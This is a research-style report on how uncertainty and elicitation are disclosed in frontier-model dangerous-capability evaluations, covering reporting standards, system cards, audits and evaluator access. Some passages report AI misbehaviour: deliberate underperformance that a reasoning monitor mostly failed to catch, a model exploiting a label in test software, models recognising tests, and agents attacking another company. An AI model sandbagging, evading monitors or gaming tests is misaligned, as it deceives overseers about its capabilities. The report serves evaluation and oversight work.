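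The reporting template by Reuel and colleagues comes closest to listing the rows of an uncertainty budget. Evaluators using it state which sources of uncertainty they considered (such as sampling, measurement, elicitation and graders), which they excluded, and what trade-offs led to those choices. They also describe their statistical methods and the assumptions behind them. An auditor could use this information to spot a missing source. But evaluators could provide all of it without giving the size of each source or combining them, so the auditor might have nothing to recompute.

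*Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov, 2026) proposes an "uncertainty certificate" modelled on the certificates that accompany calibrated instruments. The certificate is a signed, dated, machine-readable file that identifies the model, its version, the dataset and the test sample. It also records the component scores, their covariance, the overall score and its interval, and the method used to compute the interval, including the random seed. It states a date after which the measurement must be repeated.

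The compliance score combines measures of accuracy, explainability and robustness. It was calculated for models trained on German credit records and for a simulated system in which one program authorises an AI agent's action and another checks it afterwards. The simulated system's two stages scored 0.937 and 0.862. The overall score is the product of the two, 0.808, with a 95% interval from 0.768 to 0.847. The certificate expires after 90 days.

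The system passes if the whole interval is above the policy threshold and fails if the whole interval is below it. If the threshold lies inside the interval, the result is undecided. The simulated system passes at a threshold of 0.75, but 0.80 lies inside its interval, so a person has to decide.

The covariance matters because both stages use the same test cases. If Sokolov and colleagues had assumed independence, the interval would have been 11% narrower, from 0.773 to 0.843. With a threshold of 0.77, the verdict would then have been a pass instead of undecided. The certificate includes both intervals, so readers can see which thresholds the assumption affects. In simulations with a known true score, 95% intervals that accounted for the shared data contained that score 94% to 97% of the time, while intervals that assumed independence contained it from 80% to almost 100% of the time.

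An auditor with the data and code could recompute everything in the certificate. Sokolov and colleagues published both for their examples, and the whole analysis takes 15 minutes on one workstation. The signature shows only that nobody has changed the file since it was issued, not that the measurement was sound.

Sokolov and colleagues did not test the certificate on dangerous capabilities, and its interval leaves out some important choices. They measured robustness by disturbing the input data and checking how much the model's predictions changed. In the simulated system, switching to another kind of disturbance raised each stage's overall score by 1.1 to 3.4 times the width of its interval. The certificate lists the kind of disturbance used, but the interval doesn't include the effect of that choice.

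Elicitation would raise the same problem in a certificate for a dangerous-capability test. An auditor could confirm that the evaluators used the prompt, tools and token budget recorded in the file, but the uncertainty interval would still describe only that setup. The certificate's expiry date could help, because the developer would have to repeat the test with the methods available by then. Each repeat would measure how much the score had improved, which would help evaluators estimate the next gap between the measured score and what better elicitation could achieve.

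## What published model reports disclose

Developers who follow STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, disclose much less than an uncertainty budget would contain. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups, which cover topics such as a test's relevance to a real threat and the developer's interpretation of the results. A grader awards one point for each criterion that a model report satisfies, half a point if the report meets only a stated minimum, and nothing otherwise. The information has to be in the model report itself, so a developer gets no credit for details that appear only in the paper that introduced a benchmark. Version 1 covers benchmarks in chemistry and biology, though McCaslin and colleagues think it could easily be extended to cybersecurity.

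Three criteria bear most directly on uncertainty.

| Criterion | Minimum (half a point) | Full credit (one point) |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation detail (3.iii) | How testers prompted the model and generated its answers, whether it had tools or a scaffold, and any fine-tuning | A high degree of detail, including how testers designed the prompts, example prompts if possible, fine-tuning data, limits on time or tokens, and settings such as temperature |
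| Uncertainty (4.ii) | A standard error, a confidence interval with its level, or another suitable measure | Also the number of runs per model, with the uncertainty clearly labelled in text, a table or a graph |
| Alternative test conditions (4.iii) | Results under major changes that matter for safety, such as different safeguards or tools, or a statement that nobody tested any | Summary statistics for those conditions, or an explanation of why nobody tested any |

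### What a compliant report can omit

Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 50% on 48 questions, with a 95% interval of 47% to 53% from ten runs. The developer publishes the prompt, explains how the prompt was written, gives the temperature and token limit, and states that the model had no tools or scaffold. It also says that it tested no other conditions because it ran out of time. This report earns full credit on all three criteria.

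A reader still can't tell whether this interval covers new questions, as with the interval in STREAM's fictional report. An interval that covers them could be as wide as 36% to 64%. The reader also has no evidence of how much another prompt or a scaffold would change the score.

The third criterion is the easiest to satisfy without data, because one sentence explaining why nobody tested other conditions receives as much credit as a table of results. That explanation is still of some use, because if a developer doesn't mention other conditions, an outsider can't tell whether it skipped those tests or ran them and kept the results private.

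STREAM's elicitation criterion requires evaluators to describe the methods they used, but not how much each method raised the score or which methods they discarded. The International Network's guidance calls for reporting both. STREAM's sample text mentions six researchers working for eight weeks, but the criterion doesn't require developers to report that kind of effort.

The same sample text describes generating five responses to each question and keeping the highest-scoring one. A model with an independent 30% chance of answering correctly each time would score 83% this way, which isn't comparable with the score of an expert who answered once. In the sample results, adding a scaffold raises the fictional model's mean score from 47.3% to 52.6%. Extending the resource limit and switching to the best of five runs then raises it to 63.7%, but a reader can't separate the effects of these two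 changes because they were made together.

Other STREAM criteria deal with some of the remaining sources of error. The table lists what an auditor could still lack if a developer fully met the relevant criteria.

| Source of error | What the developer has to report | What an auditor could still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | The number of questions and some measure of uncertainty | Item-level results, and whether the interval covers new questions |
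| Answer key | Who wrote it and any quality checks | The share of answers that are wrong |
| Automated grader | Whether anyone compared it with other graders, and a measure of agreement | Whether it grades too strictly or too leniently, and by how much |
| Prompt | How testers designed it, with an example if possible | Scores with other prompts |
| Elicitation | The methods, settings and limits | The gain from each method, and any estimate of the remaining gap |

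STREAM grades the reporting and not the quality of the test, so a high grade is no evidence that a score is accurate.

### Three reports from spring 2025

In October 2025, Reed and two colleagues, who had all helped write STREAM, applied it to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of them graded most evaluations independently, but only one made the initial assessment of the Gemini report. All three then discussed the grades and settled the few remaining disagreements by majority vote. They sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising the grades.

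Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met in at least one report, another eight were only partly met, and seven were not met in any report. These totals use each criterion's best grade across all evaluations and reports, and no single evaluation met nearly as many. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological threats. The best results for a single evaluation were 11 of 23 in the Claude report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report.

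Only the Gemini report gave labelled confidence intervals for its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, but it left out human scores, which the other two reports included. None of the three therefore gave readers both a measure of how noisy the model's score was and an expert score to compare it with.

None of the reports described elicitation in full or specified what combination of results would have led the developer to a different conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not explain how it would combine the results into a judgement. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may withhold elicitation details because they could help attackers or have commercial value. They accept that developers may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole instead of setting binding thresholds, but recommend publishing an indicative set of results that would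 signal higher risk.

These three reports were among the most detailed available at the time, so they don't represent the whole industry. They are also more than a year old. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed, so their grades are a baseline for later reports.

### Whether the results support the safety claims

A report can disclose its results clearly without explaining why they indicate safety. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a 2025 post from AI Lab Watch, which follows AI companies' safety practices, criticized OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for this. OpenAI had concluded that its models were close to the threshold of giving novices meaningful help with biological threats but had not yet reached it. According to AI Lab Watch, o3 did well on one of four biology tests and matched or beat experts on the other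 three, but OpenAI didn't explain why these results fell short of its threshold.

The objection is somewhat overstated for ProtocolQA, where how o3 compared with experts depended on which expert score was used. But OpenAI had not explained which score mattered for its decision, so the main criticism still applies.

In explaining its conclusion about Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic repeatedly noted that the model was less capable than Claude Opus 4. AI Lab Watch pointed out that a weaker model can still have a dangerous capability, particularly when the developer suspects that the stronger model has it.

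AI Lab Watch also argued that weak elicitation made the scores too low. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. METR had measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. The gap between METR's and Anthropic's scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the improvement Anthropic found from Sonnet 3.6 to 3.7. In another case, Google DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it recalculated the result to allow several attempts.

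The developers had acknowledged some of these limits in their reports. OpenAI called its evaluations a lower bound, and Anthropic wrote that its RE-Bench scores were not directly comparable with METR's. AI Lab Watch replied that Anthropic should have explained the difference. AI Lab Watch describes its own examples of poor elicitation as cherry-picked, so they show how large the errors can be but not their typical size. More systematic evidence is needed for its broader claim that reported capabilities are substantially weaker than true ones across the companies.

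### GPT-6 Astra's biology tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) explains much more about how the company reached its conclusions. It gives an indicative threshold for each biology test and describes where the threshold came from. Astra exceeded the thresholds on three of four tests, so OpenAI treats it as High in biology, meaning it might give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

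OpenAI gives two scores for each test, one as measured and one that counts refusals as correct answers. The last column of the table estimates the uncertainty in each score from the score itself and the number of questions, treating the questions as independent. This estimate is deliberately wide because it ignores averaging over several runs and partial credit, either of which would usually narrow it.

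| Test | Questions | Score | Refusals counted as correct | Threshold | Estimated 95% interval for the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% | 50% to 61% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% | 32% to 51% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% | 51% to 76% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% | 41% to 56% |

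Each interval lies wholly on one side of its threshold, so sampling error alone is unlikely to change any of these results. Accounting for related questions also makes little difference. TroubleshootingBench has three questions on each of 52 laboratory protocols. If questions on the same protocol had a correlation of 0.3, the benchmark's interval would widen to about 39% to 58%, still above the threshold.

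The treatment of refusals matters more, because Astra's score on the tacit-knowledge test exceeds the threshold only if refusals don't count as wrong answers. The two published scores imply that Astra got 38 questions right and that OpenAI counted another 16 as correct because the model had refused or had not fully answered. Leaving out those 16 gives 38 of 44, or 86%, which is also above the threshold. On ProtocolQA, counting refusals as correct raises the upper end of the interval to about 55%, just above the threshold of 54%.

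OpenAI describes that threshold, 54%, as the 80th-percentile score among its 19 experts, but its o3 report called it the experts' consensus score. Both descriptions could be correct, but an auditor would need the experts' individual answers to check.

OpenAI's text doesn't give the number of runs for these tests, but an auditor can infer a minimum from the published scores. A single run of the 322-question Virology Capabilities Test can't produce the published score of 55.78%, because 179 correct answers would give 55.59% and 180 would give 55.90%. If every run covered all the questions, it would take at least five runs to produce both published scores.

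SecureBio also tested a pre-release version of Astra on the Virology Capabilities Test and got 57.8%, leaving out refused questions. Applying that rule to OpenAI's two scores gives about 60.2%, so the two testers' results nearly agree, with a gap of about 2.4 percentage points. A reader who didn't know SecureBio's rule could have compared 57.8% with OpenAI's 63.1%, which counts refusals as correct, and found a gap of 5.3 points.

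### Low scores and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's next conclusion, that Astra doesn't reach the Critical level in biology, depends more on low scores. A Critical model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering process without human help. Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests that OpenAI now uses for this level. It scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600 for predicting how well variants of a virus shell package genetic material, and 0.40 against 0.60 for predicting how mutations affect a human protein called SHP2. The other two tests concern whether coronaviruses can enter cells and how a virus that infects bacteria will evolve.

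OpenAI gives no interval for the virus-shell score in its text, but it does give the sample size, 1,100 sequences. The score is a Spearman correlation. If the sequences are independent, a standard approximation gives an interval of about 0.48 to 0.57, so the choice of sequences is unlikely to explain why the score fell below 0.600. The approximation doesn't show whether the model would have devised a better prediction method in another run, or with more time or different software.

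The thresholds are also uncertain. OpenAI set those for the three newest tests partly through internal discussion and a survey of 14 external experts, and says this was difficult. An auditor can check that 0.40 is below the 0.60 threshold but can't derive that threshold from the published information. If the 14 experts gave very different answers, an uncertainty budget should include that variation.

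A model could also score low because it deliberately underperforms. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch covert underperformance. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment doesn't show that it deliberately underperformed on the biology tests.

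### STREAM grades for four Astra tests

One reader assigned the grades below for this report, without the second grader or company review that Reed and colleagues had. The grades follow Reed and colleagues' rule that a criterion is partly met only if the developer provides every element of the minimum. They cover the written text, though labelled error bars in a chart would also earn credit for uncertainty. ExploitBench is a hacking test, so it falls outside STREAM's current scope, but the same three criteria can be applied to it.

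| Test | Items | Elicitation detail (3.iii) | Runs and interval (4.ii) | Alternative conditions (4.iii) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 questions | Not met: only a general statement about elicitation | Not met: neither given | Not met: none given |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 questions | Not met: only a general statement about elicitation | Not met: neither given | Not met: none given |
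| SHP2 protein function | 411 mutations, about half withheld for the test | Not met: describes the data, but not the prompt or sampling | Not met: neither given | Met: 0.40 for Astra, 0.35 for a helpful-only version |
| ExploitBench | 41 vulnerabilities | Not met: describes inputs, tools and attempts, but not the agent software | Not met: five attempts per vulnerability, no interval | Partly met: full score even at the lowest reasoning effort tested |

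OpenAI says in general terms that it tried a variety of elicitation methods, including prompting and scaffolds where relevant, but a reader can't tell which methods it tried on which test. It adds that the results are a lower bound, but this doesn't help an auditor judge the size of the elicitation gap.

OpenAI gives much more detail about a test in which Astra had to break into a widely used web browser. The model worked in Codex, OpenAI's standard coding agent, at the highest named reasoning effort, with web access and up to 64 copies working under it. Experts gave it a goal but no ideas. It succeeded after 29 hours against a version of the browser that lacked some security protections, and after another 12 hours against the official release. This description would at least partly meet the elicitation criterion. OpenAI doesn't give the number of attempts, but that matters less here because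 one verified success is enough to show that the model can do the task.

In the same report, OpenAI fully meets the uncertainty criterion for the experiment on deliberate underperformance by specifying 400 questions, three samples per question and 95% Wilson intervals. But a reader can't tell whether the sample size in the interval formula was the 400 questions or the 1,200 answers. At an accuracy of 84.8%, the interval would be about ±3.5 points with 400 and ±2.0 with 1,200. Pooling the answers would make the interval too narrow for a claim about new questions, as Miller warned.

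Some of the most useful disclosures fall outside these three criteria. OpenAI retired a protein-binding test partly because some earlier versions of Astra had used a label in the test software, which included the phrase "single_true", to work out how many correct answers each question had. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI thinks the result may be inflated because the model remembered old vulnerabilities. In one task, it failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different one and used that. If every vulnerability counts as a simple success, 41 successes out of 41 give a Wilson interval of 91% to 100%, but this interval doesn't account for clues in the test software or remembered vulnerabilities.

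### Comparisons in Anthropic's 2026 reports

Anthropic bases some of its conclusions on comparisons between models, which require different evidence. In its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic concludes that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Claude Mythos 5 across its internal hacking tests, and that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the hacking tests in the report.

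To claim that a new model is stronger than another, a developer needs to show a difference larger than chance would produce, but to claim that it is no stronger, the developer needs to set a limit on how much stronger it could be. Suppose two models each score 50% on the same 300 questions, with a correlation of 0.5 between their results. The 95% interval for the difference is about ±5.7 points, so the new model could still be more than five points better. STREAM requires developers to report the uncertainty of each score but not of the difference. To check a claim about "overall" capability, an auditor also needs to know how the developer weighted the tests.

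Developers can make comparisons easier by keeping the same tests, but old tests may stop distinguishing between strong models. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines Anthropic's judgement about whether that model could replace or speed up expert researchers working on chemical or biological weapons. To MCNAIR's knowledge, the newest automated test Anthropic uses for this threshold first appeared in May 2026, in the report on Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI replaced two of its three tests for the comparable threshold before releasing Astra. The new tests use unpublished laboratory data, which lowers the risk that a model has seen the answers, but they have fewer past scores for comparison.

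### NIST's draft and Evaluation Cards

NIST released its draft guidance on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and accepted comments until 31 March. Its three parts cover choosing tests, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The guidance is voluntary, and NIST calls the practices in it preliminary. It applies to language models and agents but leaves out human uplift trials and expert red teaming, which developers also use to judge dangerous capabilities. NIST expects to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation.

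Keller and colleagues distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy in a separate NIST publication, and this distinction would fill a gap in STREAM. If developers had to state which of the two their interval describes, readers would know whether the interval covers new questions.

Evaluation Cards, the reporting system by Reuel and colleagues, puts published results into a common format so that software can look for missing information. Reuel and colleagues drew its contents from 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists. The system links each score to the exact benchmark, subset and scoring rule behind it, so readers are less likely to compare two results that share only a name. It also flags missing settings and results that differ between organisations.

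Reuel and colleagues applied their documentation scheme to public results and found that the typical benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation the scheme covers. Where a developer and an outside tester had both reported results, the outside testers had filled in 16.6% of the fields needed to rerun the evaluation, and the developers none.

The system's flag for differing results, which uses a threshold of 5%, also needs information about uncertainty to be useful. If 5% means five percentage points, chance alone could often trigger the flag on small tests. In Miller's illustration with 100 questions, two single runs of the same model on the same questions would differ by more than five points about 39% of the time. An auditor who had the number of runs and the item-level results could work out which differences need an explanation.

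Evaluators can leave fields blank, which makes the system easier to adopt but also lets them omit the uncertainty. Reuel and colleagues also leave some decisions to other records, such as pilot runs and commitments made before testing, because published reports rarely include these. An auditor who wants to know how many prompts or scaffolds a developer tried would have to look in those records, if the developer kept them.

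## Checking evidence that cannot be published

A developer may keep all the records an auditor needs but have good reasons not to publish them. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. Benchmark writers also have reason to withhold their questions, because later models may train on published ones and score well without having the skill.

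Questions can also leak without publication. An evaluator who tests a model through the developer's online service sends the developer every question and has to trust the developer's promise not to keep them. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, explain that the alternative is for the developer to hand over the model's weights and risk losing its intellectual property. Developers almost never do this, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods are particularly poor at protecting the evaluator.

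The table shows which checks an outsider can still do if a developer withholds one kind of material and releases the rest.

| Withheld material | Usual reasons | Recompute | Rerun | Re-estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answer key | Misuse, contamination | Yes, from item-level scores | No | Yes, with other questions |
| The model's responses | Misuse | Yes, if the auditor accepts the grades | Yes | Yes |
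| Prompts, agent software and other elicitation methods | Misuse, commercial secrecy | Yes | No | Yes, but a different score is hard to explain |
| The tested version of the model | Misuse, commercial secrecy | Yes | No | Only for the released version |

Withholding elicitation methods also makes disagreements harder to resolve. OpenAI notes that the software around a model can affect how the model uses tools and recovers from mistakes. An auditor who can't see the developer's software can't tell whether it explains a higher score.

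### What developers can nearly always publish

None of these reasons applies to the counts behind a score. A developer can publish the number of questions, groups of related questions, runs and refusals, along with the formula for the interval, without helping an attacker or revealing a test item. The same is true of the four counts that compare an automated grader with experts.

Item-level scores are usually safe to release as well. For the Virology Capabilities Test, a developer could release a table of ones and zeros with a row for each of the 322 questions and a column for each run. Labels that name a pathogen or technique might show an attacker where the model is strong, so the developer could use arbitrary codes instead, with a shared code for questions about the same experiment. An auditor could then recompute the interval, separate the variation between questions from the variation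 between runs, and correct for related questions.

Developers can also describe their elicitation effort without publishing the methods. For instance, they could number the setups they tried from 1 to 14 and give the score, token budget and working hours for each. The prompts and code that produced the scores may have to stay private, along with hazardous questions and answers, working exploits, and any data used to train the model not to refuse.

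### Redacted examples

A developer can publish a few questions and responses with the hazardous details removed. Readers learn what kind of task the test contains and how strictly the graders marked the responses, but they can't check the score.

Readers need to know how the developer chose the examples. If graders marked 20% of responses wrongly, five randomly chosen responses would all have correct grades about 33% of the time, so even a random sample this small can easily miss a serious problem. If the developer picked the five by hand, readers can't calculate that probability.

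An outside evaluator's own report can also contain redactions. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, Sato wrote in an online comment on METR's behalf that it had redacted details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He added that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. Readers can't verify that, but they at least know what kinds of material are missing. He also described the published evaluation as "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact".

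### Attestation

When a third party attests to withheld material, the public can check who made the statement and whether the reasoning makes sense, but has to trust the third party's account of what it saw.

For its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received the unredacted report and other materials from Anthropic. It assessed the redactions by four criteria, including how much they covered and whether METR agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them. For an earlier review, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. METR tries to mark each conclusion in its reviews that depends on non-public evidence, so readers can see which ones they have to take on trust.

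An attestation about redactions doesn't cover evidence that the developer never put in the report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* gives an example from Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic did not request comments on specific redactions, but the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal AI research tests and a staff survey, and gave only summaries of the results. METR had seen some of that evidence through other work, but it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out.

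An attestation about a capability score is much more useful if it contains numbers than if it only states that the grading was sound. Suppose a developer reports a score of 50% against a threshold of 60%. The auditor recomputes the interval, then regrades 60 randomly chosen responses and agrees with every grade. The one-sided 95% upper limit on the share of wrong grades is then about 5%, so grading errors could move the score by at most about five points. The auditor can publish the sample size, the sampling method and the number of disagreements without revealing any response, and readers can then calculate this limit themselves.

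### Tiered disclosure and assurance levels

Under tiered disclosure, different readers receive different versions of the same evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose that the public get a summarised or redacted audit report, while boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators get the full one. A regulator could then recompute a result that the public can't, but the public would still depend on the regulator to notice a problem and act on it.

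Brundage and colleagues also want each audit to come with an AI Assurance Level (AAL), which indicates how far readers can rely on the audit's conclusions.

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on information from the company. It is the recommended starting point for frontier AI in general.
- AAL-2 involves more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a wider look at the organisation. It is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
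- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out materially significant deception by the company.

An assurance level is different from a statistical confidence level. An AAL-4 audit could confirm beyond doubt that a developer ran ten attempts at one hacking task and reported them honestly, but this would not narrow the confidence interval. A high assurance level would help establish whether the developer left out runs or prompts that gave higher scores, which no confidence interval accounts for.

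The proposal would also have auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions change. For example, an audited estimate of a model's hacking ability might lapse when someone publishes much better agent software.

### Contracted and government testing

An outside team can also run its own tests. OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early model checkpoints since GPT-4 and lets outside teams apply their own methods. For GPT-5, these evaluations covered topics including offensive cybersecurity and the feasibility of planning laboratory work.

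Such re-estimates can differ a lot from the developer's own result. For example, METR reported a RE-Bench score of 0.51 for Claude Sonnet 3.6, while Anthropic reported 0.21. Anyone could see that gap because both organisations had published a score, but finding its cause would require access to both setups. An auditor with that access could start from Anthropic's setup and replace one component at a time with METR's until the score rose.

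Government institutes can use information that private evaluators don't have, and AISI points out that state-backed evaluators have the expertise to bring national-security information into their tests. This may make the threat model more realistic, but the public couldn't see any secret information, just as it can't see a developer's internal files.

Contracts can limit both kinds of testing. Outside evaluators typically receive limited access, technical information and time. The agreed scope can also restrict which questions they investigate. When METR investigated the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, its staff spent six days on OpenAI's premises and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. According to MINT Research, the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose during training.

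Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The companies also choose their reviewers. NPR describes the relationship as lopsided and notes potential conflicts of interest.

One such conflict arises when a company pays its auditor. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Brundage leads, refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, though it accepts credits for using their models. For auditing on a larger scale, Brundage has suggested pooled industry funding or a rule that lets companies pay for audits but not choose the auditor. Under that rule, a company couldn't reward an auditor for a favourable result by hiring it again.

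### Double-blind tests

In August 2026, AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing its weights, and Google never saw their prompts. The test ran in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory the hardware's owner can't read. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the software that coordinated the test.

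Google and the evaluators each submitted code and encrypted material, and each side had to approve the other's code before anything ran. Both could hide parts of their code that contained trade secrets, but the hidden parts could use only functions from an agreed list, none of which could send data over a network. Once both sides had approved, the enclave decrypted the prompts and the weights and ran the test. In AVERI's run, only AVERI could decrypt the responses and grade them.

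The method removes two of the reasons for withholding evidence, because the evaluators' questions and the developer's model both stay private. But the pilot did not fully follow its design. MINT Research reports that some of Google's code was too complex to bring within the rules, so AVERI agreed to run code it couldn't inspect. Google's own services also signed and checked the proof that the enclave was running the approved software, so an evaluator who suspected Google of cheating would still have had to partly trust it.

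The public learned even less, because AVERI gave Google a confidential report and nobody published a score for the model. The test used prompts about harmful content and a small model that fitted on one graphics processor, so it was not a dangerous-capability evaluation of a leading system. It was still an advance on the 2024 trial in OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, which used an open model in place of one of Anthropic's and a tiny sample of a biology dataset. NIST has since announced, in *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreed to work with OpenMined on such methods.

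Elicitation would be harder to fit into this procedure than a fixed list of questions. Testers improve a setup by repeatedly changing it and looking at the results, and each new piece of code would need approval from both sides. If every change took a day to approve, a team could try about 20 setups in a month. The procedure required less than 5% more computing, but legal agreements and code review took a lot of work.

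### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works within the developer with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic gave six METR staff this access in October 2026, with company computers, office space and internal tools. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks.

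In November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The table compares Apollo's terms with those of three other arrangements.

| Evaluator and developer | What the evaluator sees | What it can publish |
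|---|---|---|
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for a review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Its findings without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories |
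| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records, over four months | Two reports, from which OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| AVERI at Google | Its own prompts and the model's responses, but not the weights | The method, but no score for the model |

METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal the redacted information. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. These terms make it harder for a developer to hide that evidence is missing, though they don't give the public the evidence itself.

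An embedded evaluator could in principle do checks that no published file allows, such as searching the developer's records for discarded runs, comparing the reported prompt with those the team rejected, and asking the testers why they stopped. It could also repeat part of the elicitation with the developer's own tools. Apollo Research (2026) adds that deep access is useful because a model that can recognise a test might behave differently in it. Evaluators who can examine a model's internals don't have to rely on its behaviour alone.

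With access to earlier versions of a model, an evaluator can find things that a test of the final version would miss. MINT Research describes an Apollo experiment on checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3. In one scenario about breaking promises, a late checkpoint sided with the grader over the developer's preferences 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier one. The experiment measured tendencies, but the same access would let an evaluator measure how a capability score changed between the tested checkpoint and the released model.

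So far, the outside auditors with the deepest access have mainly examined other questions. OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment (whether models act as their developers intend) and on safeguards. At Anthropic, METR has employee-like access. SecureBio reviews the biological and chemical evidence there, so it is the outside group best placed to check a biology score, but it has the lowest of three tiers of access and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after its current review.

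### Audit cards

A reader who can't see the evidence needs to know how the auditor worked. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard summary that covers who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Throughout the summary, the auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

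Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on each part of the card. A report got 2 for comprehensive information, 1 for minimal information and 0 for none.

| Part of the card | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the auditors evaluated | 1.25 |
| How they evaluated it | 1.15 |
| Justification of choices | 1.10 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 |
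| Who the auditors are | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Selection and payment of auditors | 0.15 |

Thirteen of the 20 reports gave no information about access, and 17 gave none about selection and payment. Many came from developers testing their own models, so the identity and payment of an auditor may have seemed irrelevant. The reports are also old, and the recent agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI disclose more about access than most of the reports did.

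Access matters most when an auditor finds no better elicitation method, because that result is much weaker evidence after two days with the public model than after three months with the weights and permission to fine-tune. As with STREAM, a high score on an audit card reflects how much was disclosed, not how good the work was. For example, an auditor gets full marks for the part on review if it states that nobody reviewed its work and explains why.

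### Open evidence or private access

In September 2026, the companies' promises of access started a debate about how outsiders should use it. Anthropic says it can't publish everything, so it will show evaluators the private information and have them share evidence and "reasoned conclusions" with the public. It hopes evaluators will come to understand its systems as well as it does. It also accepts that they need expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish.

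Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make evaluation results useful once companies have granted access. Six people with company laptops might recompute every uncertainty interval for the capability scores in a model report, or they might only read the report and find it reasonable. The public could tell which they had done only if they published their work. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argues in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

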